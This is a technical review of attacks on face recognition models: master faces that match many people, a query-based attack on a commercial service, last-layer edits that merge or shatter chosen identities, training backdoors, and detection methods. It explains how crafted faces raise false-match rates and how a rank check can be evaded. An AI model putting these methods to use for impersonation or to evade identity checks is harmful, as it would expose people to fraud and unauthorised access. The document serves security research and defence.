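### Old master faces on new models

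Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, asked whether a master face works on a model its maker did not have. They tested the images published by the Nguyen and Shmelkin groups on six newer models: ArcFace, CurricularFace, MagFace, QMagFace and the two versions of ElasticFace. They used all of LFW and two other collections, one with many children's faces and one with varied poses.

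At an FMR of 0.1%, each master face matched an average of 0.01% to 0.31% of the people. On the older models, a single master face had matched 17% to 22%, and the totals of 40% and more were for nine faces together. An ordinary photograph would match about 0.1% of other photographs at this threshold. It could match a slightly larger share of people, because Terhörst and colleagues counted a person as matched if any photograph of that person matched. The master faces were therefore no better than ordinary faces.

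The 0.31% at the top of the range is doubtful. It is for ElasticFace on one collection, where the published table gives 0.19% at a threshold ten times as lax. A stricter threshold cannot match more people, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Either way, the effect of the old images had disappeared. On LFW, no master face averaged more than 0.07%.

The LFW result also helps to explain the failure. Both research groups had used LFW to make their master faces, yet once the model had changed, those faces did no better on LFW than on the other collections.

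Terhörst and colleagues conclude that master faces may threaten only the model they were made for. Their experiment supports this for the images they tested, which came from searches on models such as FaceNet, SphereFace and Dlib. It does not show whether master faces made on one modern model would work on another, or whether an attacker could learn enough about an unknown model to make new ones for it.

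### How many people could one face match in a perfect model?

Terhörst and colleagues also argue that the threat should shrink as models improve. They imagine a model that separates everyone perfectly, so that any two people's embeddings are more than a distance r apart, where r is the match threshold. They define three quantities for a sphere in d dimensions:

- The capacity N(r, d) is the largest number of people that fit on the sphere under this condition.
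- The maximum coverage C(r, d) is the largest number of such people who can all lie within r of one master face.
- The maximum effectiveness is C/N, the share of a full sphere that one face can match.

Exact values are hard to compute in many dimensions, so the researchers solved the problem numerically for 3 to 10 dimensions, fitted a formula to each quantity, and extrapolated to 128 and 512 dimensions. In their formulas, capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, but coverage grows only as d³, so coverage becomes a negligible share of capacity. They warn that the extrapolated values give only a rough idea of the magnitude.

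The cubic formula cannot be right in high dimensions, as a short calculation shows. Let m be the master face's embedding and t the cosine threshold. Place each person exactly at the threshold:

eᵢ = t m + √(1 − t²) uᵢ

Here uᵢ is a direction at right angles to m. The cosine between two such people is

eᵢ · eⱼ = t² + (1 − t²)(uᵢ · uⱼ)

The model can tell them apart if this is less than t, which simplifies to

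uᵢ · uⱼ < t / (1 + t)

It remains to count how many directions uᵢ can all be more than ψ = arccos(t / (1 + t)) apart. Suppose directions are added one at a time. Once no more fit, every point on the sphere of possible directions must be within ψ of a chosen one, or there would be room for another. Caps of angle ψ around the chosen directions therefore cover the sphere, so their number is at least 1 divided by the share of the sphere that one cap covers. This is the Chabauty–Shannon–Wyner bound. Since ψ is less than 90° for any positive t, that share shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added, and the number of people grows exponentially.

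Terhörst and colleagues use r = 1.18 for an FMR of 0.1%, which corresponds to t = 0.304 and ψ = 76.5°. In 512 dimensions, the bound guarantees room for at least 20 million distinguishable people who all match one face. The cubic formula gives about 4.5 million, which is too low. The capacity formula gives about 10¹⁰⁶, far above the limit of roughly 10⁴⁴ set by a classical upper bound by Rankin.

The conclusion about shares still looks sound. The same covering argument gives a capacity of at least about a trillion. If both quantities are near their minimums, one face could match about one in 50,000 people on a full sphere. This is an estimate, because the argument gives only a lower bound for each quantity.

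The weak point is the assumption that the sphere is full. The world's population is less than 1% of a trillion, and a company's staff is a far smaller fraction. Even if a model separates people perfectly, a small population could still cluster within matching distance of one point. For any single face to match only a small share of a population, people must be spread evenly as well as separated. Otherwise, a model could tell all 5,749 people in LFW apart and still let one face match them all.

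A large group can share a master face when its members' average cosine is only about 0.09, well below the 0.304 at which two people match each other. This is also why another of Terhörst and colleagues' objections does not hold. They argue that people in a dense cluster would probably match each other already, so the model would make visible errors. Their optimism about future models has better support, since newer models left the attacker with much lower coverage in Friedlander and colleagues' measurements.

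### Learning the shape of an unknown model

In 2026, Paik, Kim, Hwang and Seo returned to the question the transfer study left open. Their attacker works only through paid access to the commercial service that the target system uses, and organisations often disclose which service that is.

Paik and colleagues treat the search as a maximum coverage problem: given a large sample of embeddings and a fixed number of tries Q, choose Q points that together match as much of the sample as possible. Finding the best choice is impractical in general, but a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the candidate that matches the most people not yet matched, is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage available from the same candidates.

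The attacker uses the service's similarity scores to build a rotated copy of its embeddings, and the sample comes from that copy. The attack chooses points using the geometry of the target before an existing reconstruction method produces a face for each one. Earlier searches ran through a face generator from the start and could miss good points.

The researchers tested the attack on open-source models and one commercial service, but not on any organisation's deployed system. The table gives the share of LFW photographs matched by at least one face, first for ordinary faces and then for crafted ones.

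| Tries | FMR | ElasticFace: ordinary / crafted | Commercial service: ordinary / crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.522% / 2.743% | 0.493% / 1.365% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.054% / 0.441% | 0.049% / 0.143% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.008% / 0.076% | 0.007% / 0.046% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 3.090% / 12.13% | 2.920% / 5.218% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.325% / 1.685% | 0.294% / 0.817% |
| 30 | 0.001% | 0.050% / 0.211% | 0.041% / 0.114% |

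Crafted faces did better in every setting, including on a second collection of 10,572 people. Across the reported results for ElasticFace and the commercial service, the gain ranged from 1.75 to 9.5 times. The largest gain came with five tries on ElasticFace at an FMR of 0.001%, where the crafted faces matched 0.076% of LFW, or at most ten photographs. Ten crafted faces matched fewer people at that threshold than five did, another sign that chance plays a large part there. The results at an FMR of 0.01% rest on more matches and show gains of five to eight times on ElasticFace and two to three times on the commercial service.

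Paik and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on the service to its scores. The service reports a confidence value, which the attacker has to convert into a cosine with an approximate formula, and small errors distort the reconstructed arrangement. They also left out a refinement step when attacking the service, so an attacker who included it might do better. Because the attack is sensitive to errors, they suggest adding noise to the scores as a defence.

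Someone who finds a locked phone would gain little in practice. With five tries at an FMR of 0.01%, the chance of unlocking it rises from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 230 if the phone uses ElasticFace, and from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 700 if it uses the commercial service. The attacker would also have to get the image past the camera, which the experiment did not test.

### Master faces without the target's scores

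Paik and colleagues also measured how much the purchased scores improve the attack. They made master faces on another modern model and tried them on ElasticFace without adapting them. At an FMR of 0.01%, five of these faces matched 0.090% of LFW, compared with 0.054% for ordinary faces and 0.441% for the adapted attack. With 30 faces, the unadapted master faces matched 1.183%, ordinary faces 0.325% and the adapted attack 1.685%.

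Master faces from one modern model can therefore work on another, which Terhörst and colleagues' test of older images could not show. The effect is less reliable on the commercial service, where five unadapted faces matched 0.039% of LFW, slightly less than ordinary faces did. Thirty unadapted faces matched 0.468%, about 1.6 times the share that ordinary faces matched.

It is hard to tell from a master face's appearance whom it will match. The master faces made for the commercial service looked like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnic backgrounds. Paik and colleagues attribute this appearance to the reconstruction method, which builds each face from a set of reference images that probably overrepresents white men. Checking only for a mismatch in apparent sex or ethnicity would catch some of these false matches, but the faces themselves look unremarkable.

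### When the system searches everyone

A modest gain against one account becomes serious when a system compares the face with everyone enrolled, as at a door that opens for any member of staff. Let ρ be the chance that at least one of the attacker's faces matches a given person. If N enrolled people are independent draws from the population, the chance that at least one of them matches is

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

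With five tries on ElasticFace at an FMR of 0.01%, ρ is 0.00441 for crafted faces and 0.00054 for ordinary ones. For 1,000 enrolled people:

- crafted faces: P = 1 − 0.99559¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%
- ordinary faces: P = 1 − 0.99946¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 42%

On the commercial service, the corresponding figures are 76% and 39%. This threshold is already too lax for a search of 1,000 people, since five ordinary strangers would unlock somebody's door almost half the time. At an FMR of 0.001%, ordinary faces would succeed about 8% of the time on ElasticFace and crafted ones about 53%. An operator who tightened the threshold until the risk from strangers seemed tolerable would still be exposed to crafted faces.

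The formula can also be turned round to find how many people a system can enrol before P exceeds a chosen limit p:

N ≤ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − ρ)

With ElasticFace set to a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, an operator could enrol up to 18 people and keep an attacker's chance of a match within five tries below 1%, provided the attacker used only ordinary faces. If the attacker used crafted faces, the limit would fall to two people.

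Real staff are not independent draws. If they resemble each other, master faces will tend to match many of them or none. The average chance of at least one match across many workplaces is then lower than the formula gives, but the chance can be higher in a workplace whose staff lie in a dense region.

### Which claims survive

A few faces can match a very large share of a population when the attacker has the model, most clearly with FaceNet, SphereFace and Dlib. Newer models do not guarantee low coverage, because the result depends on the rest of the system. Friedlander and colleagues found coverage of 6% to 9% with nine faces, while Nazari reached 45.7% on CosFace with one method of aligning photographs.

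No one has shown that nine faces can match anything close to 40% of a population without access to the model. The master faces published in 2020 and 2021 are useless against the newer models that Terhörst and colleagues tested. But the 2026 experiments contradicted their broader suggestion that an attacker needs the exact model to do better than ordinary photographs. In those experiments, access to the same commercial service was enough to at least double the success rate at an FMR of 0.01%.

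## Can a system be altered to misrecognise only chosen people?

Someone who can edit a face recognition model can change the numbers in a single matrix to make it match two chosen people with each other, or fail to match different photographs of one chosen person. When Zehavi and colleagues did this to FaceNet, merging two people worked about 95% of the time and shattering one person about 97% of the time, while accuracy on the LFW benchmark hardly changed.

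Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. Most backdoors need a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, but this one responds to the chosen people's ordinary faces.

### Merging two people

The last step of a model like FaceNet multiplies a long list of numbers by a matrix W. The result, scaled to length one, is the embedding. The attacker replaces W with PW, where P is a matrix that removes one direction from the embedding space. PW is the same size as W, so the model's structure does not change.

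Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and three strangers sat at right angles to each other. The direction that separates A from B is A − B = (1, −1, 0). Removing it replaces the first two numbers of every embedding with their average:

- A = (1, 0, 0) moves to (½, ½, 0)
- B = (0, 1, 0) moves to (½, ½, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 1) stays where it is

A and B are now the same point. In three dimensions, however, the change can also affect other people. A fourth person at (0.6, 0, 0.8) moves to (0.3, 0.3, 0.8), a turn of 25°. Their cosine with B rises from 0 to 0.47, enough for a false match at a threshold of 0.44.

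In 512 dimensions this side effect almost disappears. If embeddings are spread evenly, a person's component h along any one direction is typically only about 0.044, so removing it hardly turns their embedding. The cosine s between two other people becomes

(s − h₁h₂) / √((1 − h₁²)(1 − h₂²))

which typically differs from s by about 0.002.

Merging A and B is harder with real photographs because the embeddings of A's photographs scatter around their average. Removing a direction shortens this average but leaves the scatter unchanged. If two photographs of the same person usually have a cosine similarity of g before the removal, a photograph of A and one of B have a similarity of about g/(2 − g) afterwards, which is 0.54 for g = 0.7 but only 0.33 for g = 0.5. Zehavi and colleagues therefore stretch the space along the direction where A and B now lie. This brings the similarity back to about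 g and leaves a photograph of A as close to one of B as to another of A.

### Shattering one person

To shatter a person, the attacker removes the direction of that person's average embedding. In three dimensions, for example, the embeddings of three photographs of the person might lie near the north pole of a globe, at (0.3, 0, 0.95), (−0.3, 0, 0.95) and (0, 0.3, 0.95). The cosine between any two is above 0.8. Setting the third number to zero flattens the globe onto the plane of its equator. The three embeddings now point east, west and north, and the cosine between any two is −1 or 0.

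What remains of each photograph's 512-dimensional feature vector points in a nearly random direction. The vectors for two photographs of the chosen person are therefore about 90° apart, like those for photographs of two different people.

### Success rates and lost accuracy

Zehavi and colleagues tested two versions of FaceNet, one trained on the VGGFace2 photograph collection and the other on CASIA-WebFace. They measured ordinary accuracy on LFW and on SLLFW, which uses the same photographs but pairs strangers who look alike. The people they merged or shattered came from a separate collection. Each row of the table shows the average of 100 attacks of each type on randomly chosen people.

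| Training photographs, test | Accuracy before | After shattering | Shattering success | After merging | Merging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

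Merging worked less well on SLLFW because its lookalike pairs require a stricter threshold. Zehavi and colleagues set every threshold to maximise accuracy rather than to keep the false match rate low. A stricter threshold at a border gate would probably also make merging less reliable and shattering more reliable.

People who look very different were no harder to merge. Photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched 98.47% of the time, and three other pairs of celebrities who differ in sex, skin colour or age gave almost the same result. This fits the geometry, since the feature vectors of nearly any two strangers are about 90° apart, whatever the people look like.

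Zehavi and colleagues report that most of their changes lowered accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points, which is equivalent to three of the 6,000 test pairs. In their published figures, this is true of 12 of the 22 experiments with a single change, and the largest loss was 0.19 points. A benchmark is therefore unlikely to reveal the change unless it happens to include the chosen people.

The attacker may need more photographs than the method appears to require. Zehavi and colleagues computed each direction from nine tenths of a person's photographs in the collection and tested on the rest, so their results do not show how well the attack would work with only two or three.

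### Several changes in one model

Each change removes one direction, so several attackers could alter the same model in turn without knowing about each other. Zehavi and colleagues shattered the identities of ten celebrities in one model, and each attack still succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. Accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. When they merged four pairs of identities in one model, the attacks succeeded 98% to 99% of the time and accuracy was 98.98%.

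The loss of accuracy grows with the number of people targeted. In *WIP*, a paper on detecting this attack, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) merged 40 pairs of people in one FaceNet model, which lowered its accuracy from 99.8% to 89.8%. Shattering 40 people lowered it by only about three points. An operator would notice errors rising tenfold or more, so the attack suits someone who wants to protect only a few people.

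Forty directions are only 8% of 512, so the large drop after merging suggests that real faces use far fewer directions than the model provides. Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found this in several leading pretrained models, whose embeddings lie close to a subspace with fewer dimensions (*Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*). The uneven spread of embeddings across directions makes the attack less effective, but the researchers call it a weak defence and propose a way for the attacker to overcome it.

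### A person who matches everyone

An attacker who controls training can target more than two people. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a model to accept the attacker as anyone. In a small share of the training pairs, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same person". The attacker does not need to know the victims, who may enrol long after training.

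Three people took turns as the attacker, each with ten pictures for training and three new ones for testing. The table shows the range of results on LFW, where the system held one photograph of each person.

| Altered training pairs | Ordinary accuracy | People matched in one try | People matched in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 93.5–94.3% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
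| 2% | 93.1–94.3% | 82–97% | 95–99% |
| 3% | 93.2–94.4% | 85–98% | 99% |

The attacker doesn't need to alter their face. The test pictures came from different cameras, with different lighting and backgrounds. The lowest result with 3% of pairs altered came from a picture taken from the side, whereas most of the training pictures were frontal.

Most current systems compare face embeddings by cosine similarity. Guo and colleagues' model instead feeds the differences between two faces' embeddings into two further network layers, which learn to decide whether the faces match. The researchers trained only those layers, so the whole backdoor lies in the decision step, which can learn an exception for one face.

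A system that uses a fixed cosine threshold cannot make such an exception. A backdoor can determine where the attacker's face lands on the sphere, but that face can match only people within the threshold angle. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tried to plant similar backdoors in five models trained with angular margins. The attacker's faces matched at most 15.2% of other people, and the highest rates came from models that had trained badly. Guo and colleagues' result is therefore a serious warning about systems with a learned decision step, but it is weak evidence about the cosine comparison that most systems use.

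### Backdoors in a whole recognition pipeline

An attacker could alter the face detector or the liveness check instead of the embedding model. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 pipelines from two face detectors, two liveness checks (which look for signs of a printed photo or a screen) and five embedding models. They tested 15 attack cases, altering at most one network at a time.

Unlike the changes to FaceNet, these attacks need a trigger. As with the FIBA patch, an insider enrols wearing a pattern that others later wear. When tested separately, backdoored networks of all three types responded to their triggers up to 99% or 100% of the time. In a pipeline, the trigger also has to get through the other networks. The table shows results for one pipeline, and its last column is the product of the three before it.

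| Altered network | Trigger | Face detected | Passed as live | Different people matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (misplaces landmarks) | Wave pattern | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector (misplaces landmarks) | Small blue square | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector (invents a face) | Wave pattern | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | Wave pattern | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
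| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Embedding model | Wave pattern | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Embedding model | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

If the detector misplaces the eyes and mouth, the alignment step tilts the face, and an unaltered embedding model then matches different people with each other. This happened 83% of the time even with a small blue square as the trigger. The embedding model was probably never trained on such tilted faces, so it could not tell them apart.

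An unaltered liveness check stopped about four in five faces with a small patch, although they were live. It seems to have passed about 96% of ordinary live faces. (The published table labels this figure as rejections, but then the pipeline would turn away nearly every honest user.)

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoored network is enough to compromise a whole system. The wave-pattern results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the pattern covers the entire face. With only the liveness check altered, the unaltered embedding model still matched 89.6% of different people who shared the pattern, so the pattern itself caused much of the matching. The results for this pipeline lack a test of the wave pattern with all three networks unaltered, which would show how much the backdoors add. The small patch gives a clearer comparison. The unaltered embedding model matched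 2.9% of different people with a patch, and the backdoored one matched 97.8%.

Physical triggers were less reliable. The researchers trained an embedding model to respond to a beige sticky note and photographed ten people holding one. About 70% of attempts succeeded when both photographs came from the same day, but only about 20% did when they came from different days. Real attacks would usually involve photographs from different days, because the insider enrols first and the others come later. Covering the note's edges with a hand or drawing on it could also make the attack fail.

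### Who could make such a change

The attacker described by Zehavi and colleagues can pass off the altered model as fine-tuned, meaning partly retrained for a particular task. People often retrain only the last layer, so a change confined to that layer looks normal. Khan and colleagues add two other possible attackers, a contractor who tunes the model for a customer and an intruder who gains access to the stored file. Comparing the file with the original would reveal the intruder's tampering, unless it coincided with an update, but not the contractor's, because the contractor was supposed to change the file.

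The edit requires little skill or computing power, but getting the altered model into a system that the chosen people will encounter is harder. A traveller who wants to use someone else's passport needs the change in the border agency's own model, so a corrupt employee or supplier is a more plausible culprit than a stranger who uploads an altered model in the hope that the agency will use it. Neither Zehavi and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested whether the change persists if the buyer retrains the last layer again.

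Guo and colleagues' backdoor requires control of the training process, which a company that sells trained models would have. Le Roux and colleagues found that an attacker can plant a backdoor with a trigger by supplying only some of the training photographs. Their backdoor still worked when one training image in 2,000 carried the trigger, but failed at one in 10,000.

### Detection without a trigger

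Most defences against backdoors look for a trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method that tests whether a model responds to a natural-looking accessory and tries to identify it. The method's top five guesses included the right accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) also assumes that an attacker has planted a trigger through the training data. Neither approach would find a trigger in a model that misrecognises two people's ordinary faces, because that attack doesn't use one.

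Zehavi and colleagues suggest checking the rank of the last matrix. Ordinary training leaves it with full rank, which means that its outputs can point in any of the 512 directions. Removing a direction lowers the rank by one, which a standard calculation reveals. But the matrix takes in more numbers than it puts out, so an attacker can fill the gap with input information unrelated to the chosen people. This restores full rank, so the check would catch only an attacker who skipped this step. The backdoor should still work, although Zehavi and colleagues report no success rates for this disguised version.

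Khan and colleagues' defence is aimed at exactly this attack and needs neither a trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The attack changes only the last layer, so the layers before it still separate the chosen people correctly. The defender takes 64 genuine and 64 impostor pairs of ordinary people and records how far apart the two images are in the last layer and in an earlier one. For any new pair, each layer then gives a score R between 0 and 1:

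R = p(impostor) / (p(genuine) + p(impostor))

Here p(impostor) measures how typical the pair's distance is of impostor pairs, and p(genuine) measures how typical it is of genuine pairs. The defence raises an alarm if the two layers' scores differ by more than a set amount. For a merged pair, the earlier layer's score is close to 1 and the last layer's is close to 0.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 FaceNet models with one merged pair each and another 1,000 with four shattered people each. With one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary pairs, it detected 95.6% of the merged pairs and 92.0% of the shattered ones. At the strictest setting tested for merged pairs, with about 16 false alarms per million, it detected 88.9%. Shattered pairs were harder to detect because the attack pushes some photographs much farther apart than others. At the strictest setting tested for them, the method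 detected 82.1%.

Restoring the matrix's rank should not help an attacker evade this check, since the two layers would still give conflicting results for the chosen people. Khan and colleagues did not test this or any other attack by someone who knows about the defence. They tested only FaceNet, whose earlier layer was 99% accurate on its own. They also expect attacks involving lookalikes to be harder to catch, because the earlier layer may not clearly distinguish them either. An attacker who also altered the earlier layers could defeat the check entirely, but that would take more than a single change to the last matrix.

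## Why does verification accuracy not reveal these weaknesses?

Verification accuracy is the share of correct decisions on pairs of ordinary photographs, but a group attack uses a face that appears in none of those pairs. The usual test also samples very few pairs, and its result can stay almost the same when a change in how the system prepares photographs makes the system far more vulnerable. In Nazari's clearest example, CosFace classified 99.65% of the LFW pairs correctly, yet nine points on the sphere matched 47.2% of the people in the same collection.

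### An average over real faces

Even a system that makes no errors on LFW's verification test can be vulnerable to a group attack. Six of the pairs labeled genuine in LFW show two different people, and Huang and colleagues have left them in so that old and new results stay comparable. A system that never erred would therefore score 99.90%. AdaFace-ViT reached that score with one alignment method, but nine points still matched 6.6% of LFW, or about 380 people.

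Accuracy is an average, so it also hides errors concentrated on one face. The best single point for CosFace matched 9.3% of LFW, or about 535 people. If a real person's photograph lay at that point, the 535 false matches would add only 0.003 percentage points to the false match rate (FMR) over all pairs of people. LFW's test has about one impostor pair per person, so there is roughly a 90% chance that it would include none of these false matches. The test cannot detect a crafted face's matches, because that face is not in the collection.

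A short calculation, which does not come from any of the papers cited here, shows that testing more pairs of real faces cannot solve this problem. Take any model with unit-length embeddings e and a threshold t below 0.5. Build a second model that shrinks each embedding slightly and appends one number that is the same for everyone:

e′ = (√(1 − c) e, √c)

The new embedding still has length one. The cosine between two faces changes from s to

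s′ = c + (1 − c)s

Both models rank pairs in the same order of similarity. If the operator moves the threshold from t to t′ = c + (1 − c)t, the second model accepts and rejects the same pairs as the first, so the two models have the same accuracy, FMR and false non-match rate (FNMR) on any set of photographs.

However, the point (0, …, 0, 1) has a cosine of √c with every face. It matches everyone if √c is at least t′, which simplifies to

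c ≥ (t / (1 − t))²

This requires a c of about 0.31 at CosFace's strict threshold of 0.359, but only 0.066 at its lax threshold of 0.204. An attacker would still need a picture that the model maps to that point. But comparing ordinary faces cannot show whether a model has one point that matches everybody or only points that match a handful of unrelated people.

### Three thousand pairs out of 16.5 million

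LFW's 5,749 people form about 16.5 million pairs, and the test includes 3,000 impostor pairs, or about 0.02% of them. The test never compares people from different folds, which rules out most pairs. *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) counts 4,281 people in the test pairs, so about a quarter of the people in LFW never appear in the test.

A group of four people forms six pairs, and the chance that the test includes any of them is about 1 in 900. Even if the test included one, the system would probably classify it correctly, since people who share a covering point need not match each other. The small sample of pairs matters more for a model that someone has altered to confuse two chosen people, because that pair would produce an error if the test included it.

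The sample is also too small to set a threshold precisely. Each fold has 300 impostor pairs, so its measured FMR can be 0 or 0.33%, but not the common target of 0.1%. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) calculates that measuring an FMR of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, requires about 370,000 impostor comparisons. That is more than 100 times as many as LFW provides.

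The true FMR at both of Nazari's thresholds remains uncertain. The strict threshold produced no false matches in 3,000 pairs, which is compatible with a true FMR anywhere from zero to 0.1% if the pairs were independent. The lax threshold produced about one false match per fold, or ten in all, which is compatible with a true FMR between about 0.16% and 0.61%. These ranges are somewhat optimistic because the same pairs were also used to choose the thresholds.

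Comparing all of LFW's photographs with one another allows a much better measurement. Fallahi and colleagues also did this, which gave about 87 million impostor comparisons. An FMR of 0.1% then corresponds to about 87,000 false matches, so there is no need to choose between rounding up and rounding down.

### One model under different alignments and thresholds

Nazari tested six models with two ways of aligning photographs: RetinaFace, which positions each face by five landmarks, and a variant of MTCNN that leaves a wide margin around the face. With RetinaFace, Nazari also compared the strict and the lax threshold. The table shows each model's accuracy and the share of LFW that nine points matched. These are points on the sphere that have not yet been turned into pictures.

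| Model | Accuracy, MTCNN | Accuracy, RetinaFace | Coverage, MTCNN, strict | Coverage, RetinaFace, strict | Coverage, RetinaFace, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 95.47% | 99.55% | 45.7% | 0.45% | 21.4% |
| CosFace | 99.65% | 99.58% | 47.2% | 0.23% | 24.6% |
| AdaFace-IR101 | 99.62% | 99.58% | 32.3% | 0.37% | 22.5% |
| AdaFace-ViT | 99.90% | 99.70% | 6.6% | 2.37% | 28.8% |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 98.97% | 97.97% | 37.3% | 41.4% | 58.1% |
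| FaceNet (VGG2) | 99.53% | 99.40% | 24.2% | 25.6% | 34.8% |

CosFace is the strongest example. Switching from RetinaFace to MTCNN reduced its errors from 25 to 21 in 6,000 pairs, while coverage rose from 13 people to about 2,700. An operator who compared the two settings by accuracy would have found almost no difference and might have chosen the dangerous one. AdaFace-IR101 followed the same pattern, with accuracy differing by about two pairs.

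The results for the other models support the claim less well. On the project page, Nazari says that accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, but this is true only of CosFace and AdaFace-IR101. ArcFace's accuracy fell by about four points (245 pairs) with MTCNN, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the bad alignment. FaceNet (CASIA) differed by one point, and both FaceNet models had slightly lower coverage with MTCNN than with RetinaFace.

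Alignment also affected how well pictures could reproduce the points. With MTCNN alignment, altered photographs kept 88% to 97% of the points' coverage, and CosFace's coverage fell only from 47.2% to 45.7%. With RetinaFace alignment, they kept 32% to 55%. AdaFace-IR101's coverage at the lax threshold, for example, fell from 22.5% to 7.2%.

### How large is the effect of rounding?

Nazari reports that the choice of rounding changed coverage by more than two orders of magnitude for every model with an angular margin. The published figures support this only for CosFace, where coverage rose 107-fold. Coverage rose 61-fold for AdaFace-IR101, 48-fold for ArcFace and 12-fold for AdaFace-ViT. For the two FaceNet models, it rose about 1.4-fold.

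Even these ratios are unreliable, because the low figures come from a search that missed better points. Based on the small-group test, nine points should match at least 36 people, or 0.63% of LFW, under the same strict settings. The nine points found by the search on CosFace matched 13 people, only four more than an attacker would match by using nine enrolled people's own photographs.

The search probably failed because it started near the centres of clusters of about 640 people each. At a strict threshold, such a centre may match almost nobody, in which case the number of matches does little to guide the search. By contrast, the centre of a group of four is already close to the best point.

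With 36 people instead of 13, the effect of rounding on CosFace falls from 107-fold to 39-fold, and the effect of alignment falls from 205-fold to 75-fold. The high figures are reliable because the search found points that match hundreds of people. A low figure means only that one search did not find a better point, so 0.23% is not evidence that CosFace is safe with RetinaFace.

The two thresholds are also farther apart than rounding alone would explain. A fold's measured FMR jumps from 0 to 0.33% at the similarity of its closest impostor pair. The nearest thresholds on either side of that jump should be almost identical, but CosFace's are 0.359 and 0.204. The procedure must have chosen among many thresholds with the same measured FMR. The experiment therefore compares a strict threshold with a much looser one, although both could be described as having "an FMR of about 0.1%" on LFW.

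Nazari's table lists the same accuracy for both thresholds, which makes accuracy look less informative than it is. The published error rates imply that CosFace made ten more false matches and one fewer false rejection at the lax threshold, which would lower its accuracy from 99.58% to about 99.43%. For FaceNet (CASIA), they imply an accuracy of 94.0% at the strict threshold and 96.6% at the lax one, but the table gives 97.97% for both. That figure must come from a third threshold. For CosFace, the corrected difference is only nine pairs in 6,000, far too small for an operator to infer that coverage had risen from under 1% to almost 25%.

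### A possible cause of the alignment effect

Nazari says that the experiments do not establish how changing the alignment affects the embeddings. A model might, for example, shift all unfamiliar-looking crops in a common direction. As in the calculation with the appended number, such a shift could leave accuracy unchanged while making it easier to match everyone at once.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The MTCNN variant made every model more vulnerable except the two FaceNet models, which come from the same developer as the variant and so probably trained on similar crops. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha et al., 2026) reports a related effect from a search of a training set for people who also appear in a test set. Blank or badly blurred training images were 3.3% of the total but accounted for 34.5% of the apparent matches. Images that a model cannot process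 well may therefore end up close to many unrelated faces.

Measuring the mean similarity between people under each alignment would test this explanation directly. A researcher could average the embeddings of all 5,749 people and square the length of the result, which almost exactly equals the mean cosine similarity between two people. In Dai and colleagues' largest model, the median similarity between strangers was about 0.001, so a well-aligned model should give a value near zero. If a common shift is the cause, CosFace's mean similarity should be clearly higher with MTCNN.

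The researcher would also need to measure similarity within each of the nine clusters, because faces tilted in different directions might shift in different directions, and the shifts might cancel out in the overall average. They would then compare each cluster's similarity with t², the approximate minimum for a large group to share a match.

A looser threshold could produce the same result without any shift. Nazari publishes thresholds only for RetinaFace, and Dai and colleagues warn that thresholds do not carry over from one detector or crop size to another. If CosFace's strict threshold with MTCNN was much lower than 0.359, that alone could explain much of the increase. Reporting the threshold and the mean similarity together would distinguish the two explanations.

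### A test that models have nearly solved

Kilany and Mahfouz still describe LFW as a key benchmark in their 2026 survey. But *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) notes that most recent systems score close to 100% on it, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Wu, Tian and colleagues trained 15 models, combining five training methods with three datasets. The models' LFW scores ranged from 99.73% to 99.82%, a difference of about five image pairs.

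Many of the people in the test also appear in the models' training data. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, looked for LFW's people in MS1MV2, a widely used training collection. Software picked the two most similar training images for each test image, and human annotators checked the results. They found that 2,009 of the people in LFW's test pairs, or 47%, were also in MS1MV2, and they identified 384 duplicate or near-duplicate images.

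This overlap has little effect on accuracy. Removing the shared people from the training data lowered accuracy on LFW by an average of 0.03 percentage points, or about two pairs. On CPLFW, a harder test with larger differences in pose, accuracy fell by 0.13 points.

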